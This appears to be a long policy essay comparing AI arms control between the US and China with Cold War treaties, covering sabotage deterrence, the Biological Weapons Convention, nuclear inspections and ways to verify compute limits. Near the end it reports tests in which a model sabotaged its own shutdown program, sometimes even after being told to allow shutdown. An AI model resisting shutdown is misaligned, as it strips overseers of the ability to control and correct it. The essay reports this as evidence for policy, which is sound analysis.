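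The proposal deserves attention because it is an attempt to find what SALT had and AI lacks, a fixed point that holds while the numbers change. But its timing differs from that of nuclear deterrence. A submarine can retaliate after an attack, so its owner has no need to hurry. A saboteur has to act before the rival finishes, because the threat is worthless after that, and this creates the same pressure to go early that missile shields and MIRVs created.

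A government planning sabotage must also know when to act. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps sees the greatest danger in the ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most tasks as well as people can. During this period, states know little about each other's abilities and intentions, so she thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that speed itself leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. On either view, a government would have poor information for judging its last chance to sabotage a rival. American analysts misjudged the accuracy of Soviet missiles even though they could watch them in flight, and outsiders can observe much less of a training run.

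James Fearon, another contributor, doubts that the motive for sabotage is as strong as MAIM requires. He thinks even very advanced AI would not enable a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence. Nobody could test such an attack realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or disconnect key systems from networks. If he is right, a country that falls behind in AI keeps its nuclear deterrent and has less need to bomb a rival's data centres. This is reassuring, because the nuclear balance would then be the fixed point for AI as well. Karl Mueller, however, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thought its rival would soon be capable of a disarming strike might still attack.

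Mueller also sorts the ways of preventing attacks on AI projects into protection, threats of retaliation and positive inducements such as transparency or shared technology. Any government that takes MAIM seriously would naturally harden its data centres, hide them and spread them out, and each step would reduce the vulnerability on which MAIM depends. Retaliation is difficult because the victim of a cyberattack or an unexplained fire may not know whom to punish. A defender of MAIM can answer that deterrence has never needed certainty, and that even a moderate chance of sabotage might make a reckless project unattractive. That is plausible for covert attacks that delay a project by months. But a threat to bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons is hard to believe, because carrying it out could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

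Much would have to change before the threat of sabotage could play the role in AI that parity played in 1972. The ABM Treaty deliberately kept both superpowers vulnerable to attack. The equivalent for AI would be an agreement to leave data centres open to attack, but data centres increasingly serve banks, hospitals and companies, and it is difficult to imagine either government promising not to defend them. The two countries have not yet accepted a balance based on MAIM, though both should take the risk it describes into account.

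### Setting norms before China catches up

*Before parity* starts from the opposite assumption, that the United States is ahead but will not stay ahead. China Books Review accepts the lesson of the nuclear record that credible arms control talks will have to wait until China has comparable abilities. Until then, it argues, Washington has a short period in which to shape the rules and should neither rush to exploit its lead nor cooperate too early, an approach it calls restrained advantage and conditional cooperation.

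The article, written before the May 2026 summit, proposed five principles for Trump to seek there. Washington would restate its red lines against attacks on civilian infrastructure and accept them for itself. When a new model crossed a defined threshold well beyond the state of the art, a pause would give others time to repair their defences. China would promise the same restraint if one of its models took the lead. Deeper cooperation would depend on measurable changes in China's behaviour in cyberspace. Both countries would also declare a common interest in keeping the most dangerous abilities from non-state groups. As an inducement, the article suggested that Anthropic's engineers could use Mythos to test the software of selected Chinese firms for weaknesses, with a cap on its use.

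The Cold War record gives this sequence some support. Washington and Moscow agreed on the hotline and the test ban in 1963, when the United States was far ahead in warheads, and waited for parity before limiting missiles. Most of the five principles resemble the 1963 agreements because they regulate conduct without limiting either side's strength. The pause is more demanding because the leader would lose part of its lead each time, and both sides would need to agree on a threshold, which again raises the problem of what to measure.

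China may object that rules written by the country that is ahead are a way of keeping it ahead, which is how the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan in 1946. The reciprocal promise partly answers this objection, because it would bind the United States if the positions were reversed. But the article expects Washington to make cooperation depend on Chinese behaviour while tightening export controls, which would strengthen the objection. The article also warns that the further behind China believes it is, the greater its incentive for sabotage. A large American lead could therefore make China more willing to attack AI projects and less willing to accept the rules against doing so.

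The public texts of the September 2026 agreement contain none of the five principles. They also do not settle whether the United States should try to negotiate limits from a position of strength, as Anthropic proposes, or wait until the two countries are closer to equal.

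## The Biological Weapons Convention and the problem of dual use

On 10 April 1972, less than seven weeks before SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Every member gives up germ weapons completely, so the negotiators did not have to balance one arsenal against another. Its subject is also closer to AI than that of any other détente agreement. Biology is dual use, meaning that it serves both civilian and military ends, and the same people and equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. The convention allows vaccines and forbids weapons, but it provides no inspectors to check which one a laboratory is making. The Soviet Union violated the convention until the country dissolved.

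### A ban on purposes

President Nixon prepared the way for the convention in November 1969 by renouncing all biological warfare without asking for anything in return. His officials thought biological weapons added little to the strength of a country with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union at first wanted a treaty that also covered chemical weapons, but dropped this demand in March 1971. That August the superpowers submitted identical drafts, according to the U.S. Department of State's history of the convention. France abstained when the UN General Assembly endorsed the text, partly because it considered the international controls inadequate. China took no part in the talks and called the convention a "sham" for leaving out chemical weapons, though it joined in 1984. The convention now has 189 member states, according to the UN disarmament office's (UNODA) page *Biological Weapons Convention*.

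Article I forbids any biological agent or toxin whose type or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", along with weapons designed to deliver it. Lawyers call this a general-purpose criterion. A laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but it could not justify a tonne of dried spores that way. Because the article names no specific germs, it also covers organisms that nobody has made yet, whereas a list of banned germs would soon be out of date.

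The drawback is that an outsider cannot see a purpose. The convention sets no maximum quantities, and even detailed knowledge of the research may not reveal what it is for. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) describes Soviet and later Russian work that made an anthrax vaccine strain resistant to several antibiotics. The stated aim was to let doctors give the live vaccine and antibiotics together. The same resistance in a deadly strain would make the disease much harder to treat.

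A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### A weapons programme inside civilian science

While Soviet diplomats were negotiating the ban, their government decided to build a new and much larger germ weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. Its main advocate was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership and wanted his country to catch up in genetic engineering. Former weapons scientists credited him with the remark, perhaps apocryphal, that the Communist Party would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Some of them thought he had little interest in weapons and mainly wanted influence and money for Soviet biology.

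The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme within civilian science. The largest part was Biopreparat, ostensibly a pharmaceutical organisation, founded a year after Moscow signed the convention. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. The Federation of American Scientists' guide *Biological Weapons* counts fewer sites and estimates that the programme employed 25,000 to 32,000 people at its peak.

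Soviet officials told their scientists that the Americans were cheating too. All the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg interviewed had heard this at KGB briefings. In fact, the United States had destroyed its germ weapons in front of reporters. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured a former American weapons laboratory that was being converted to cancer research, and he complained that the visit was superficial. Senior intelligence officers probably knew the truth, but others could believe that the work had moved to universities and drug companies. They had no way to check, because the convention defined banned work by its purpose.

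Washington had also encouraged the suspicion by running a deception operation in the late 1960s that falsely hinted at a secret American programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the operation "a horrendous mistake", according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of their 2012 book. American intelligence on the Soviet programme in the 1970s was meagre and often of doubtful value, and the programme's full scale became clear only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

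### The Sverdlovsk leak

In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, after workers removed a clogged air filter and did not replace it. Sahl and colleagues report that at least 66 people died, and that people fell ill up to 4 kilometres away and animals up to 50 kilometres away. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives the official count of 96 cases and 66 deaths but also cites witnesses who put the toll at about 105. The KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. According to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*, Russian and American researchers who later interviewed survivors traced the outbreak to the military site and put the death toll at 68.

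The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention, but the leak alone did not prove it. Documents collected by the National Security Archive show that some scientists thought the spores could also have escaped from defensive research, which the convention permits. Genetics could not settle the question either. Decades later, Sahl and colleagues sequenced bacterial DNA from the tissue of two victims and found a natural strain with no sign of engineering. The best evidence of a violation was the scale of production, which only someone inside the plant could have measured.

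Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, ordered an end to the programme in 1992 and admitted its existence. The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban* reports that his deputy foreign minister said the banned work had gone on from 1946 until March 1992. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have gone back to denying that the programme existed.

### The failed protocol of 2001

From 1995 to 2001, the convention's members negotiated a protocol to check compliance. The draft would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept routine visits to them, and allow investigations when another member complained. The United States rejected it on 25 July 2001. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of American drug companies and biodefence research. The talks collapsed, and the convention still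 has no inspectors.

The objections that the visits were too weak and that they were too intrusive can both be true of biology. Suppose a country has 1,000 biological plants and secretly makes weapons in five of them. On a short visit, inspectors recognise a weapons plant 90% of the time but also raise the alarm at 5% of the innocent ones. If they visit every plant, they will raise about 54 alarms, of which only four or five are real. To find out which, they need to see production records, strains and manufacturing methods, which companies want to keep from competitors.

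The United States also had secrets to protect. In September 2001, the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb to understand the threat. American officials considered the work defensive, but they would probably have been more suspicious if a Russian laboratory had done the same.

### Which technologies governments can limit

The trouble with the protocol fits a general theory. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, *International Organization*, 2023) points out that almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, yet governments have managed to limit many weapons. It uses two variables to explain why they have limited some and not others. One is how easily an outsider can tell military versions of a technology from civilian ones, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. The other is how deeply the technology is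 integrated into the armed forces and the economy, which determines how many unrelated secrets the monitoring would expose.

Vaynman and Volpe applied this to 24 technologies, some of which changed position over time.

| | Few, specialised uses | Many uses in the armed forces or economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: long-range missiles after 1970, early satellites | Agreements with limited or no inspection: warships, aircraft, tanks |
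| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreements with intrusive inspection: nuclear fuel production, chemical weapons | "Dead zone": biotechnology since 1953, cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970 |

When the United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme and its missile force. Washington therefore demanded inspections of both, and Moscow refused. By the time of the SALT negotiations in the early 1970s, Soviet missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known launch pads. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections. Better satellites helped, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that missiles and space rockets had also become easier to tell apart.

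The United States and the Soviet Union held talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979 but never agreed on a ban, even though they signed SALT II during the same period. Soviet negotiators wanted to include the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was civilian but struggled to prove it. Inspections might have helped, but the Reagan administration later thought they would reveal too much, because satellites by then served so many purposes.

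Biology and AI are harder for the theory to explain than missiles are. The Biological Weapons Convention falls in the dead zone, where the theory predicts no agreements. Vaynman and Volpe still count it as support for their theory because it could not be verified and so was badly flawed. That is fair, but it means the theory is better at predicting which agreements will work than which ones governments will sign.

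They expect AI to fall into the dead zone as well. A military AI system will probably look like a civilian one from outside, with the differences in its code. Letting a rival study that code could reveal weaknesses in many other weapons and products. This reasoning is persuasive, but it goes beyond their evidence. They left out technologies, such as electricity, that only improve other weapons, and they describe AI itself as an enabling technology. Their data therefore support a prediction about AI-guided drones better than one about a general-purpose model. Technologies can also change category, as missiles did, and AI could leave the dead zone if armies come to use systems that look distinctive from outside.

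### One model, many users

Anthropic's Mythos shows how little may separate the defensive and offensive uses of an AI model. Dodge and Hochberg report that it found thousands of unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser and one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Defenders can use a list of such flaws to repair software, and attackers can use the same list to break in. A very large quantity of germs at least suggests a weapon, but a large number of copies of a model does not, because a company that serves millions of customers needs more copies than any army does.

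Whether an AI model is misused depends on what people do with it. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its commercial programming assistant, for 80–90% of the work in a spying campaign. The group attacked about thirty companies and government bodies and broke into about four of them. Even when regulating its own companies, a government can struggle to define what it wants to restrict. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as export-controlled, and the company withdrew two models, Mythos and Fable, from public release. According to Dodge and Hochberg, it was unclear whether the order covered the models themselves, their use or both.

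Chinese armed forces also buy AI that is on general sale. In 2025, Reuters reviewed Chinese procurement records and found about a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can use. The Soviet Union had to disguise its weapons laboratories as civilian ones, but an army that buys a commercial model needs no such disguise. A treaty meant to keep the model from the army would have to keep it from hospitals and shops too, or rely on the army's promise not to use it.

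Open-weight models are even harder to limit. Their developers publish the numerical values, or weights, that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download, change and run it. DeepSeek released such a model, R1, in January 2025, and within weeks Microsoft, Amazon, Tencent and Huawei were offering it to customers. According to Y. Tony Yang's *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (2026), Chinese models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, grew from a small minority in February 2026 to a majority in September. No government can recall the copies, so if Beijing and Washington later agreed that a published model was too dangerous, their agreement would bind the developer but hardly anyone else who had it.

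Open release removes one obstacle to testing. An American laboratory can download a Chinese model and check whether it gives useful help with biological weapons, without asking China for access or learning anything the developer has not already made public. Neither government can test a model this way if the other keeps it private.

### The case against an AI treaty

Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the United States should not seek arms control for AI at all. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that has long been sceptical of arms control, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability that depends on chips, factories, talent and energy. To treat it as a class of weapons is, in their words,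 a "category error". One model can write a legal brief in the morning, a fraudulent email at noon and help design a protein in the evening, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. (The authors disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the part of the article that contains this passage, working from a conversation with one of them, and that they edited it.)

They also expect China to cheat. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure its own members did not. Because China is behind in models and chips, it would gain from any rule that slowed everyone else. They want Washington to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and expertise, and to develop AI as fast as possible.

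Critics who charge that states cheat on arms control agreements stress Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War, but the Soviet germ programme is better evidence. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same terms in the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Soviet Union spent the next twenty years violating them on an enormous scale. Any AI agreement that bans some uses of the technology but leaves the technology in place and has no inspections would invite the same behaviour.

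The Soviet cheating did the United States little harm, however. Nixon had given up germ weapons before there was a treaty because he thought the country did not need them, and American nuclear forces still deterred a Soviet attack of any kind. The convention therefore took away almost nothing that Washington wanted to keep. A government can sign an unverified ban with little risk if it would observe the ban anyway and can live with the other side's violations. A promise not to train more capable AI models does not meet these conditions, because a secret violation might give the violator a decisive lead.

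Their account of China's motives is less convincing. If China wanted arms control to slow its rivals, it should have welcomed the American calls for a slowdown in September 2026. Instead, Beijing dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls as an attempt to hold China back, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). China's proposals for AI governance, as Dodge and Hochberg describe them, emphasise sharing technology and building new institutions. These proposals may well serve Chinese interests, but they would do so by spreading AI and giving Beijing a say over the rules.

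Their alternative also requires monitoring. They report that Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers that allegedly contained restricted American chips, and that at least eleven Chinese organisations sought access to such chips through cloud services. To stop this, Washington would have to know where the chips are and who is using them. Inspectors of a limit on compute would mainly want the same information.

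### Limits on particular uses

The category error, if it is one, affects agreements that cap AI itself, but not agreements about what governments may do with it. Vaynman and Volpe recommend the second kind for technologies in the dead zone, with governments regulating observable behaviour rather than possession. The drawback, they say, is that a violation becomes visible only after it has done damage.

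The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. In the Second World War, the main powers in Europe did not use these weapons against each other on the battlefield, largely because each expected retaliation. Japan, which had signed but not ratified the protocol, used both kinds against China, which could not retaliate in kind. So a ban on use works best between countries that can identify an attacker and hit back. The United States and China are strong enough to hit back, but the victim of a cyberattack run by AI agents may not know who launched it.

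The Lima statement on human control over nuclear weapons is so far the clearest US–China example of a limit on one use of AI. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, anticipates the objection in an Asialink article that this was diplomatic "low-hanging fruit". Even if it was, neither government has an obvious reason to want a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so the statement meets the test that the Biological Weapons Convention met for the United States. A promise not to use AI agents against hospitals or power grids would be harder to keep, since armed forces may want that option in a war.

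An agreement could also cover one dangerous capability. Both governments could require developers to test whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and to withhold or safeguard any model that can. This would restrict some models but leave most commercial and military work alone.

The strongest argument for such a rule is that both countries have reason to fear third parties. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber 2026) cites five cases, made public by Anthropic, of people who concealed which country they were in and tried to get Claude to help them enhance germs or toxins. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at a leading Beijing university, warns that small groups or even individuals could gain abilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax in 1993, and letters containing anthrax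 killed five people in the United States in 2001.

This changes the incentive to cheat. The Soviet Union hoped to gain from weapons that it controlled, but neither Washington nor Beijing gains if a cult learns to make a plague. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a security interest in AI safety even if it does not trust China, share its best models or slow down. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation says the two countries do not need common laws to cooperate on AI safety. His proposals, summarised in ITIF's *China US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025), include joint research, incident reporting and red-team testing, in which experts deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

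Some incentive to cheat would remain, because safeguards cost money and annoy customers. A ban on releasing certain open models would hurt Chinese companies in particular, since open release has helped them win users abroad. A shared danger does not guarantee caution either. The Soviet weapons programme continued for more than a decade after the Sverdlovsk leak killed Soviet citizens near the plant.

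The two governments may also fear different things. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI. According to *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026), his first concern was that deepfakes and influence operations could upset social stability, and his second was cyberattacks. He did not mention human extinction. Cyberattacks by third parties are therefore an easier subject for an agreement than AI that escapes human control. However, Chinese experts quoted in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) say that the winner of an AI race would not escape its risks.

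Dodge and Hochberg give some evidence for the fear of losing control. They cite 2025 tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even after the testers had told it to allow the shutdown. They take this as a reason to stop powerful models from spreading. But they also expect China to keep building its own, and Americans would be safer if those models could be switched off. Washington could therefore benefit from helping China with this problem, as long as the help did not also make China's models more capable.

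### A pathogen and not a missile

Yang thinks the Cold War hotline has misled people about what the United States and China need. Nuclear weapons belong to a few states, are kept in known places and are controlled through a chain of command, whereas AI models spread from user to user across borders. By several accounts, he writes, the channel agreed in September 2026 is for now just an open line between Bessent and He, with no standing technical staff. Yang would prefer an early-warning system like the ones countries use for disease.

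*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, proposes that serious AI incidents be reported within about 72 hours. It argues that aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all began with narrow, practical steps like this one, before there was a comprehensive treaty.

Two features of disease surveillance would suit AI. Doctors and laboratories report what they see without first deciding who is to blame, and they share samples so that others can recognise the same germ. Companies and security agencies could likewise report an AI model that had attacked computer systems on its own or helped someone with a biological weapon, and share the traces it left behind. The reports would concern incidents, so nobody would have to open a laboratory to inspection or prove that a model was civilian.

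The comparison also shows that governments may not report honestly. China concealed the extent of the SARS outbreak in early 2003, and in January 2020 it held back the genome of the new coronavirus for more than a week. After SARS, governments agreed to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of identifying a possible international emergency. They also let the organisation act on reports from other sources and ask the country concerned to respond. A reporting system for AI would need a similar rule, so that a warning from a company or a foreign laboratory could start an inquiry even if the government responsible said nothing.

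Surveillance of this kind detects pathogens only after they have escaped. Sverdlovsk became known abroad because anthrax spores escaped from the plant, and even then Moscow blamed contaminated meat for thirteen years. The rest of the Soviet programme leaked nothing that foreign doctors could detect, and Western governments learned its size from people who had worked in it.

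## Nuclear inspections and whether limits on AI can be verified

The Soviet germ weapons programme stayed hidden for two decades because no foreigner had the right to look for it. In nuclear arms control, by contrast, inspectors gradually gained access. The superpowers could not agree in 1963 on how often to inspect each other's territory, but twenty-five years later American inspectors were living beside a Soviet missile factory. Supporters of limits on AI hope that verification, or checking that another party is keeping an agreement, can develop in the same way. Much of it would work today for large data centres that their owners declare. It would fail first for small, hidden sites, and better training methods keep reducing the size of the site needed to cheat.

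### Three inspections or seven

By early 1963 Washington and Moscow both said they wanted to ban all nuclear tests. Each could already detect tests in the atmosphere from outside the other's territory, because the wind carried radioactive debris across borders. Underground tests were harder to identify because seismograph readings did not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so verifying a ban would occasionally require on-site inspections. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven, as Daley recounts in *Proving the Negative* (2026).

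In Daley's view, both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, not findings from seismology. Opponents of a ban could easily increase that doubt by pointing out that a bomb in a large underground cavity shakes the ground much less. American scientists confirmed this in 1966, when they set off a small nuclear explosion in a cavity in a Mississippi salt dome and found that the signal was about seventy times weaker. But a country that wanted to cheat would also have to dig the cavity in suitable rock and hide the digging, which opponents assumed would be easy and supporters assumed would be hard.

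The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 avoided the problem of inspections by leaving out underground tests. It banned tests only in the atmosphere, space and the sea, where the United States and the Soviet Union could each check compliance without the other's permission. Both countries moved their tests underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development.

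### A radar in the wrong place

SALT I also covered only what each side could check for itself. It relied on national technical means, which are satellites and other sensors that operate from outside the other side's territory. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately conceal its own weapons. A joint commission heard complaints in private. The Soviet Union objected there to shelters that covered American missile silos during construction, and the United States eventually stopped using them.

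The hardest case began in mid-1983, when an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to be on the border, facing outwards, but this radar was hundreds of kilometres from the border and faced northeast across a vast stretch of Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The photographs showed the radar's location and orientation but could not establish its purpose.

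The dispute over the radar lasted six years. President Reagan formally accused the Soviet Union of a violation in January 1984, and the Soviets responded by complaining about American radars in Greenland and Britain. In September 1987 they let a group of American congressmen walk through the unfinished building, and the next month they stopped construction. Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted in October 1989 that the radar broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union tore it down. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout. It could wait because it had found the radar long before the radar could work, and because one misplaced radar would not have protected the Soviet Union from attack.

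### Inspectors at the factory gate

The INF Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the deadline of 1 June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American, while inspectors from the other side watched. The terms went far beyond anything Moscow had accepted before:

- Each side listed its missiles and where it kept them, and the other side's inspectors checked the lists on the spot during the treaty's first three months.
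- Each side could make short-notice visits to listed sites, 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five.
- Each side could station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, day and night, for up to thirteen years.

The American inspectors lived at Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains, and the Soviet ones at Magna, Utah. The Votkinsk plant had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still made the permitted SS-25, whose first stage looked very similar. The Americans therefore checked every vehicle large enough to carry an SS-20 and could X-ray its load. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, this is how the two countries kept a treaty without trusting each other. Fujimoto and Benz describe how a radiation detector could also distinguish the two missiles. The SS-20 carried three warheads and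 the SS-25 one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons, which inspectors could measure without opening anything.

START added more kinds of inspection in 1991, and New START, signed in 2010, allowed 18 inspections a year. Under New START, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while a cover hid their design. The later treaties were much more intrusive than SALT I. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) try to measure such differences and draw lessons for AI.

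| Agreement | How each side checked | What the checks left open |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Its own sensors | Underground tests, which the treaty allowed |
| SALT I, 1972 | Satellites | How many warheads each missile carried |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Satellites, visits, inspectors at a factory gate | Sites that neither side had listed |
| New START, 2010 | Satellites, 18 visits a year, exchanges of data | Warheads in storage |

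None of these inspection regimes outlasted the political relationship between Washington and Moscow. INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile and left the INF Treaty in 2019. New START inspections stopped in early 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

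### Why a rival may refuse a good inspection

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that governments seldom agree to limit arms because inspection is difficult. They say monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a country is complying, but not so much that it helps an enemy attack, and often no level of monitoring does both. One of their cases is Iraq in the 1990s, where United Nations inspectors needed access to sensitive sites to find out whether the country still had banned weapons, but the same access could show the United States what to bomb.

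To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a country has 100 secret military sites and is cheating at five of them. Inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a violation when they see one.

| Sites opened | Chance of finding at least one violation |
|---|---|
| 10 | 42% |
| 20 | 68% |
| 45 | 95% |

A host that believes opening more than 20 sites would expose its defences can reach an agreement with a rival that accepts 68% certainty, but not with one that insists on 95%.

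The superpowers faced this problem in 1987. American negotiators had demanded the right to inspect suspicious sites almost anywhere at short notice. When the Soviet Union accepted the principle, American intelligence agencies, military services and defence companies realised that Soviet officers would be visiting them too. The United States then settled for inspections of listed sites.

The INF Treaty eased the trade-off in two ways. It banned whole types of missile, so inspectors did not need to count a permitted stock, and a single missile of a banned type would have proved a violation. Inspectors at a factory gate also learned what came out of the plant without learning much about what went on inside. The covers on New START warheads similarly limited what inspectors learned. Daley wants AI inspections to have this property, which he calls "filterability". The country under inspection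 should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on.

Daley doubts that anyone can yet do this for a large computing centre, which may serve research, commercial products and intelligence work at once. Even harmless-looking reports could reveal how often a company runs experiments or how quickly a country can mobilise its chips. Better AI would extract more from the same reports, so a country has to consider what a rival could learn from them years later. Daley expects a vicious circle in which fear of spying limits access, limited access leaves doubt, and domestic opponents use the doubt to demand more access. This convincingly explains how the test ban talks failed, and each stage has an obvious counterpart in AI.

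### What inspectors of AI could check

*Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), by Panda and James McKeon, points out that proposals for AI often mix two nuclear models. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether material from a country's civilian nuclear industry has gone missing. Arms control verification checks whether another government is keeping a particular agreement. A US–China limit on AI would need some of both, because each government would be accountable for private companies.

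Inspectors would mostly look at compute, since the chips, buildings and electricity behind a large model are physical. The main options have very different strengths.

| Check | What it detects | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How much compute an owner has, and whether new chips disappear | Older chips whose owners are unknown, and what any chip is doing | Feasible for new chips, incomplete for old ones |
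| Satellite search for data centres | Sites that use more than about 10 megawatts | Smaller or disguised sites | In use now |
| Power use | Large, steady demand for electricity | The difference between AI training and other heavy computing | Ready for rough detection |
| Records of training runs | False statements about declared runs | Runs that nobody declared | Billing records exist, but tamper-resistant meters need years of work |
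| Inspectors inside companies | Code, research plans and the accounts of staff | Secret projects elsewhere | Starting with private evaluators, but not with a rival government's |

**Counting chips** is easier because few companies make the most advanced ones or the parts and machines they require. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only one makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored building. China would also have to let inspectors into its own chip factories, and it has reason to distrust any register of chips, because Washington could use the register to enforce export controls.

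Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, and it located the buildings for just 15% of the total. It attributed 1.12 million of the roughly 4.5 million chips without a named owner to China. Governments with spies and legal powers would do better, but a cheat would need only a small share of the chips they missed.

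*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests first testing some checks by using them to enforce export controls. A seller could ask a customer at short notice to send back particular chips, which a customer who had smuggled them abroad could not do. A trusted server could also check a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. The timing method assumes that nobody has copied the secret key that identifies the chip.

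**Data centres and power use** are the closest AI equivalent to the missile silos of SALT I. A big data centre has distinctive cooling equipment that shows up in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Below that, data centres look increasingly like ordinary buildings, and there are far more buildings to search.

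Electricity meters can detect sites too small for satellites to find reliably, if the host country shares the readings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of the language model BLOOM, which used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, less than one sixtieth of what satellites can reliably find. But power readings cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often they would raise a false alarm.

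**Records of training runs** could show what declared chips have been doing. Cloud companies already record who used which chips and for how long, for billing. Software that reads such data has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but only where nobody was trying to fool it. For a stronger check, a developer could save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors could then rerun a few stretches of the training on chips they trust and see whether the results match.

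Meters built into AI chips would count operations directly. Ansari estimates that one design would take up less than 1% of an H100's surface, but nobody has a working prototype. Development would take 18 months to four years, and installing enough of the new chips would take another four years. Ansari rates 20 hardware methods, and the ones most needed for a treaty are the least developed.

Training records also contain a company's most valuable secrets. An article in Lawfare explains how cryptography may help. A company could run an agreed program on its private data and prove to a rival government that it had used the right program and data, while revealing only the result. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses the related problem of checking the data that enters and leaves a computing centre when neither side trusts the other's chips.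 Both methods protect secrets better than an on-site inspection would, but neither can prove that no other computing centre exists.

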